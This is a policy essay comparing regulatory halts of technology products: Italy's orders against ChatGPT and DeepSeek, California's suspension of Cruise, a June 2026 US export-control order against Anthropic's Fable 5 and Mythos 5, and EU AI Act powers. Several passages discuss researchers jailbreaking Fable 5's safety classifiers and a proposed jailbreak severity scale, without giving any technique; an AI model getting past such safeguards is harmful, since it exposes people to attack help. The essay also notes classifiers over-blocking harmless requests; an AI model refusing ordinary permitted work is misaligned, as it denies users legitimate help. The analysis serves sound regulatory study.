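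OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the first order. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given people in the EU a form to refuse the use of their data for training.

OpenAI could finish the measures required for ChatGPT's return within three weeks. A child could pass the age check by typing a false date of birth, and the Garante left proper age verification until later. The Garante later accused OpenAI of never running a required information campaign, which was due two weeks after the service returned. If so, OpenAI met the conditions for returning but not one that fell due afterwards. A regulator that ends a halt in exchange for promises loses most of its bargaining power when the product returns, so it should make the important measures a condition of restarting. However, some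 of those measures may take months, and users would have to do without the product until then.

### What Italian programmers did during the ban

The ban gave economists a rare chance to measure the effects of a regulator suddenly removing an AI product. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries, using public records of their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They published two versions of the study, with rather different results.

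Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. They measured output by releases, which are finished, downloadable versions of a program. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about 50 per cent over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.

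The 50 per cent fall meant only about a dozen fewer releases a day, because the sample had fewer than 1,000 such Italian users and about 2.4 per cent of them published a release on a normal day. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear effect on the same users' other activity, or on users who listed no organisation.

The second version, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaces the first. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and counts a wider range of work. It found no significant effect on output overall, although Italian users closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks). Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that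 ChatGPT had been giving these users faulty code whose errors they were slow to notice, but add that it may instead have distracted them.

People who quote the 50 per cent figure as the harm done by Italy's ban are therefore using a result that its own authors have since replaced. But the newer study doesn't show that bans are harmless. It covers four working days before Easter, when programmers could still use Copilot and other chatbots. A long halt would have done much more harm to a firm that had built its business on one model.

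Both versions found that Italians quickly looked for ways around the block, usually a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the 2023 study estimated they would have been without the ban. Over the week, use of Tor bridges, which hide a user's location and are hard for websites to detect, rose by about 9.4 per cent. Tor has few users, and a search doesn't prove that anyone got around the block, so the study doesn't show how many Italians kept using ChatGPT and giving OpenAI their data.

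A national block that people can evade with a VPN would still protect most ordinary users from a chatbot's bad advice, because most people won't bother with a VPN. It would be far less effective against a few people determined to misuse a model, since they would be the most likely to get around it.

### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It notified OpenAI of the alleged violations in January 2024. That November it imposed a €15 million fine and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount.

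A year later a judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no longer been the right authority to make it. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU from one establishment deals mainly with a lead authority, the one in the country where it is based. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks into the Italian case, the Irish authority told the company that it recognised the subsidiary as its European base.

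The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. If jurisdiction depended on whether each violation was finished or continuing, a court would have to examine the merits to determine which authority should have handled the case. Authorities in other countries had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

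Her rule is clear and easy to apply, but it also lets a company change its regulator in the middle of a case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes a critique by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who note that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante acted, so the dates don't suggest that it went to Ireland to escape the Italian order, but another company could move for that reason.

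The judgment concerned the fine and did not affect the 2023 halt. It also noted that Article 66 of the GDPR allows any national authority to take provisional measures when it must act urgently to protect people, even if another country's authority is leading the case. These measures can last up to three months. An authority outside Ireland could therefore still halt ChatGPT in its own territory long enough to negotiate, though it would usually have to leave the final decision to the Irish authority. In Italy, the halt led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, while the fine took 19 months and no longer stands.

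### DeepSeek, which did not cooperate

On 30 January 2025 the Garante used the same power against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times within a few days. The Garante had asked the companies what data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Garante Privacy (2026) lists the order among the regulator's main actions of 2025.

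DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but news outlets reported that its website still worked in Italy. The Garante did not set a list of conditions or negotiate a return, because the companies would not accept that it had any authority over them. DeepSeek had also published its R1 model for anyone to download, so people could run copies whatever the companies did.

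The Garante had the same legal power over OpenAI and DeepSeek. But OpenAI had paying customers in Europe, was setting up an office there and faced other European authorities that might have copied Italy, while DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free from China. An order can stop a foreign company's product only if the company wants to keep doing business in the country, or if the regulator can reach whoever controls access, such as an app store or an internet provider. The large American developers resemble OpenAI in this respect, but a foreign developer that gives its models away has much less to lose by ignoring an order.

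### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise needed state permission to run its taxis in California. It held one DMV permit to deploy driverless cars commercially and another to test them.

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

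Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. In its order to Cruise, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the video it saw at that meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. According to *Cruise shuts down self-driving cars due to California safety concerns*, a Cruise spokesperson disputed this account and said the company had shared the material promptly and without being asked. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had played, or tried to play, the whole video for regulators over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. So Cruise may not have edited the footage to deceive anyone, but its staff knew about the dragging, which was the most important fact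 about the accident.

On 24 October the DMV suspended both permits, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the grounds. For the deployment permit, the DMV found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For the testing permit, it found that Cruise's conduct created an unreasonable risk to the public and that safety required an immediate suspension. The taxi was operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might make the same mistake.

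Under the rule then in force, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, California normally had to give a company 30 days' written notice before suspending a deployment permit. The DMV relied on exceptions that let it act immediately. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing about the testing permit, but a request would not have lifted the suspension. Police could impound any car operated in violation of the order.

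The suspension took effect as soon as the DMV ordered it, but by then Cruise's taxis had carried passengers for 22 days after the accident, including 11 days after the DMV had the full video. The DMV caused some of that delay, but it could have started its assessment ten days earlier if Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October. The DMV gave other companies a strong reason to be frank by treating the omission as a ground for suspension. A British inspector couldn't serve a prohibition notice just because a manager had withheld information.

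Under the order, Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver at the wheel. It could also legally have kept running driverless taxis in other states, but it soon stopped those too. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the taxi business. California had still not restored the driverless permits. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension probably wasn't the only cause, but Cruise had lost more than a year in its main market while rivals kept operating.

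### California's graduated powers

In August 2023, two months before the suspension, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet while it investigated, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed. If it had refused, the DMV would have had to choose between giving in and acting against its permits. Ayres and Braithwaite had seen the same problem in television licensing. The DMV used its strongest sanction only after somebody had been badly hurt.

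California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that add several enforcement steps less severe than suspension (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

| Power | Who can use it | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law | Police | 1 July 2026 |
| Order to keep cars out of an emergency area | Local emergency officials | 1 July 2026 |
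| Limits on a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather | DMV | Probably 28 April 2026 |
| Suspension or revocation of a permit | DMV | Before 2023 |

The DMV brought some of the rules into force immediately and phased in others. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* confirms the July date for the emergency provisions. The DMV's announcement gives no separate start date for the power to limit fleets and operations, so the DMV could probably use it from April.

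A company has 72 hours to respond to a notice of noncompliance, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. When an emergency official closes an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that repeated or severe noncompliance can lead to "incremental enforcement actions", up to the loss of a permit.

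This is close to an enforcement pyramid, with notices at the base and revocation at the top. The rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, but notices should work best against common, visible faults. If a company receives 50 notices for blocking junctions, the DMV can act on the pattern before anyone is hurt. Pulling over with a person under the car was so rare that traffic notices would probably never have revealed the fault.

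Limiting the number of users might also work less well for AI models than limiting fleet size does for cars. If each taxi is equally dangerous, halving the fleet roughly halves the expected number of injuries. Halving the number of people who can use a chatbot would similarly halve the harm from bad medical advice. It would reduce the risk much less for a model that could help somebody make a weapon, because one user might be enough to cause the harm.

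### A notice and a permit

OpenAI had not needed permission to launch ChatGPT in Italy, so the Garante had to find a legal ground for stopping it. Once the Garante had set its terms, ChatGPT could return by meeting them. A prohibition notice works in much the same way. In California, by contrast, the DMV suspended permits it had already granted to Cruise. It set no time limit on the suspension and said it would not reinstate the permits until the company had met its requirements "to the department's satisfaction".

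The difference between a notice and a permit matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Suppose the regulator's experts and the company's experts disagree about a fault. Under a notice, the regulator needs enough evidence to justify the halt, and the company can restart when it believes it has fixed the fault, though it risks punishment if it is wrong. Under a permit, the company stays off the market until it convinces the regulator. A permit therefore protects the public better if the company's experts are wrong, but if they are right, it can keep a safe product away from people for a long time, and the company may go out of business in the meantime.

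A permit also helps a regulator learn about a product before anything goes wrong. California now makes a company test ordinary driverless cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The safety case has to cover "artificial intelligence safety" as well as the hardware. The Garante had no comparable file on ChatGPT and learned about the March bug from newspapers.

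However, tests of this size catch only common faults. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless car 100 times as deadly would still have about a 94 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without killing anyone. Cruise's cars had driven several million miles without a driver before one dragged a pedestrian. The safety case is meant to cover dangers too rare to appear in testing, but it can include only those that somebody has thought of.

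A permit also doesn't settle which regulator is in charge. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) noted that the DMV shared jurisdiction over driverless cars with the California Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023, the commission voted to let Cruise expand its paid service in San Francisco without limit, over the city's objections. About a week later, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

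Apart from its permit system, California had the advantage that Cruise's cars were on public streets, where police could see and impound them. Even if Italy had required a permit for chatbots, it could not have impounded DeepSeek's servers in China.

The United States, Britain and the European Union have no general permit of this kind for frontier models. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require come closest, but they are not licences. A developer can release a model without a regulator's permission, so the American government had no permit it could suspend when it acted against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Until a legislature creates such a permit, an official who wants to halt a frontier model will have to find a suitable power in existing law, as the Garante did.

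## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to order the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic switched both off worldwide that night, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

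### From launch to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive work. The company offered Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Researchers call getting past such safeguards jailbreaking.

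A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily let the government test their models before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Anthropic, private firms, and American and British government testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The government then approved the release, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

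Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told senior officials about this on Thursday evening, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* in the newsletter keepingpacenews. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, but *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Both models were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

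Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, often sends these letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

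Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

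### Why everyone lost access

In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they are, so a German student in Boston counts as one. A company can usually estimate which country a user is in from their internet address, but it can't determine their nationality that way. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, so the company cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

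OpenAI had an easier task in Italy, because it could obey the Garante by blocking access from the country. Lutnick's order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have prevented some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from using the model.

Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, but Lutnick required an "individually-validated license". Licensing of this kind suits a shipment of chips to a known buyer, but it would be unworkable for a chatbot that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use.

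### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

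Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the vulnerabilities in the report were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

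These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Sacks was mainly describing how Anthropic behaved, while Anthropic was describing how little the jailbreak exposed. Anthropic's June 12 statement and later timeline neither mention nor deny a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. An unnamed official had already told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. So Sacks is probably right that officials asked and Anthropic declined.

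Anthropic had little time to consider such a request. Amazon told officials about the jailbreak on Thursday evening, so any request that followed must have come within a day of the letter. Anthropic later took up to 18 days to add a new safeguard. If it could not have produced an adequate fix in a few hours, its only real choices that Friday were to withdraw Fable 5 or refuse. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask when officials had first raised the problem and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to remedy it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

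Sacks's account also suggests why Lutnick wrote an order about foreigners that closed the service to Americans too. Officials wanted Fable 5 fixed or withdrawn, but American law gave them no obvious way to order a company to withdraw a model. The licence requirement had much the same effect because Anthropic couldn't apply it user by user.

Most of the published evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic. The company later tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Commerce has not published a technical assessment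 that counters this evidence.

However, Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they show only that this particular output was harmless. Officials also worried, reasonably, that someone who found a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards might find a larger one. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and the safeguards keep the public from using its more dangerous abilities. Anthropic answers that testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities, though it expects that someone eventually will.

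The government's motives were also in doubt. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right. In separate litigation over the blacklisting, one federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), while a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling establishes why Lutnick acted, but the dispute made it more important for him to give reasons.

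### Kessler's testimony

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to defend his budget. His answers about Anthropic, which S&P Global (2026) reported, are the fullest official explanation of how the order came about.

Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and did not have to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but "is informed" letters don't need their approval. This may not settle the matter. The four members of Congress had written that the export control statute Lutnick relied on requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology to control, and had asked whether Commerce complied.

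Kessler would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Rep. Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said the job belonged to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI already had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release. Kessler's reported answers don't establish whether CAISI had examined Amazon's jailbreak by the time Lutnick signed the letter.

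Asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This is Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that persuasion works better when a severe sanction backs it. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This is some sign that the approach works, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway.

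The theory also requires regulators to treat cooperative firms gently, and Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for testing before its release. If the government did approve the launch, other developers could conclude that cooperation offers little protection, but if they believe Sacks, they will conclude that refusing a request is dangerous. For developers to draw either lesson clearly, Commerce would need to say publicly what Anthropic did wrong. Kessler told the committee that the controls were a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

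### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

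The first provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a programmer in Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could answer that a Chinese agency might use an account opened in Canada. That would justify covering more than the listed countries, though perhaps not all foreigners.

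A more basic question is whether anything was exported. When a customer sends Fable 5 a request, Anthropic's servers process it and return an answer. Lawyers have considered three things that might count as the export.

The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A ban on exporting them would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but not its foreign customers, which is nearly the opposite of what the government wanted.

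Customers do receive the models' answers, and Rozenshtein suggests that some answers about cyberattacks might count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without identifying any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help to build. The theory would also be hard to apply to harmless answers, such as a recipe given to a foreign user.

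That leaves access to the running model, which the order in effect restricted. BIS has long taken a narrow view of remote access. In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to produce data and sends the data abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014. In 2016 BIS explained that a person who could access a technology has not received it until it is actually revealed.

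Commerce might reply that a rented computer is a poor comparison, because the customer supplies the expertise, whereas Fable 5 supplies its own. It might also point to distillation, in which somebody asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It would be odd to treat access to a model more strictly because somebody might copy it with similar effort.

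In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is weak evidence by itself, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, but BIS's own opinions support the same conclusion. Commerce would probably have had the weaker case in court over ordinary customers.

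### The Legion lawsuit

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). It had been using Fable 5 to build its products, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

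Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable 5's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion dropped it after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which still wouldn't know whether the order was lawful. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had sued partly for this reason. "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company", he asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. A developer under such an order has a strong reason to negotiate instead of suing, since a court might take longer than an agreement.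 If every order ends in an agreement, the legal question may stay open for years.

### Lutnick's letter beside a prohibition notice

A British prohibition notice and Lutnick's letter both stop an activity before any judge has considered the evidence. The resemblance mostly ends there.

| | Prohibition notice | Lutnick's letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated risk** | Serious personal injury | Use by foreign military intelligence |
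| **Reasons** | Must specify what creates the risk | Named no specific fault |
| **Conditions for lifting** | Remedy the stated matters, then restart | None; in force until a later letter |
| **Appeal** | To a tribunal | No independent tribunal |
| **Publicity** | Public register | Confidential, until the press got a copy |
| **Technical competence** | Inspector, with specialists if needed | Signed by a cabinet secretary; Kessler credited CAISI with the assessment |

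Lutnick named a risk but did not explain how Fable 5 created it, so Anthropic had to work out which fault he meant. Similarly, if an inspector closed a stairway without mentioning corrosion, the owner would not know whether to replace the treads or the handrail.

The letter set no conditions, so people in and around the administration supplied their own. Sacks said Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks and was outside Anthropic's control. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes an Axios source who thought the condition might come down to an "attitude fix". Only Sacks's condition resembles one that an inspector could put in a notice, and if it meant making Fable 5 impossible to jailbreak, Anthropic believed that no developer could meet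 it.

An independent appeal would have helped here. A British tribunal could have applied the *Chevron* ruling by testing Fable 5 as it stood on 12 June and comparing it with other public models. In the US, the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Companies can appeal some BIS decisions to the Under Secretary, but that was Kessler, who would have had to overrule his own superior, Lutnick. However, Commerce lifted the controls within 18 days, whereas Chevron waited 22 months for a tribunal. Anthropic might well have preferred to negotiate even if a tribunal had been available.

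Commerce doesn't publish "is informed" letters. Anthropic disclosed the order within hours, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so secrecy achieved little except to keep other developers from learning what standard they had to meet. Publishing a working jailbreak would let attackers use it, but Commerce could have given Anthropic the details in confidence and published a general description of the fault.

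As for competence, the inspector on Chevron's vessel brought three specialist colleagues, and they struck the steel before he served his notice. CAISI's staff may have been just as thorough, but Commerce has not described what they did. BIS is short of technical staff. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress for $11.7 million and 38 positions to add engineers and other technical experts to its licensing unit.

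### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which inconveniences Anthropic's customers.

A 99 per cent success rate gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic monitors for repeated misuse. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure applies only to Amazon's technique, not to jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

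Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment included the old safeguards, it gives little support to the shutdown, though strong safeguards can still have a gap.

When Lutnick lifted the controls, he recorded three promises from Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published more specific commitments to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

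A British inspector could have required the new classifier in an improvement notice, because Anthropic could finish it and both sides could test it, but not a promise to keep looking for security risks, because that work has no end point. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or "should circumstances change", and Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so. Commerce therefore kept the bargaining power that the Garante lost when ChatGPT returned. But Anthropic can't tell how much compliance is enough, and an official who wanted to punish it for something else could probably find a promise it had arguably broken.

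The order may also change which models developers are willing to release. Security experts warned in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that companies might remove model abilities that defenders use to find weaknesses in their own software. A developer that fears a shutdown over a minor jailbreak will block too much, which mostly hurts people who follow the rules.

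### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

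Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

They add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise the level if they think the scoring understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the fault soon, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first question, the scoring stops and the provisional level is CJS-0.

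Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have scored high, because no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero, because weaker models could produce the same results. The first question would then have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. Since Anthropic helped to write the scale, that result is a reason for some suspicion of it. But the question is a sensible one for an official considering whether to halt a single model, because halting Fable 5 doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who can get the same help from GPT-5.5.

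The scale works less well as a measure of overall danger. Suppose five companies release models next year that can each find flaws that no current tool can find. Once all five are widely available, jailbreaking any one of them would score zero, because it would add nothing to what attackers could get from the other four. Attackers would be much better equipped than they are now, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model made no difference. A regulator would then need to act against all five at once, or set a limit that doesn't depend on what competitors sell.

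The draft also leaves open when a government should step in. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds to a jailbreak, and promises to start work immediately on the most severe ones. Officials could use the same levels, for instance by requiring a fix within a set time for a CJS-2 and a halt for a CJS-4. They would still need someone other than the developer to score the jailbreaks.

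## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the direct power over AI models that Lutnick lacked. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, without a court's permission, to ask a developer to make a general-purpose model safer or take it off the European market, and to fine one that refuses.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The EU's AI Act puts duties on a model's provider, normally the developer that supplies it in the EU. Article 53 requires every provider to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

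Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

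Article 55 works much like a British general duty. A provider can sign the EU's Code of Practice for these models or comply in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, checks whether the provider has done enough.

### Alerts, questions and tests

A case can begin with a warning from independent experts. The Commission has recruited 60 of them to a panel that advises the AI Office, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the test for systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires more than half the panel to support an alert. The Commission doesn't have to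 act on an alert, and it can use its powers without one.

The next step is usually a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to state in the request its legal basis, the information it wants, the deadline and the fines for false answers. The provider "shall supply" the information.

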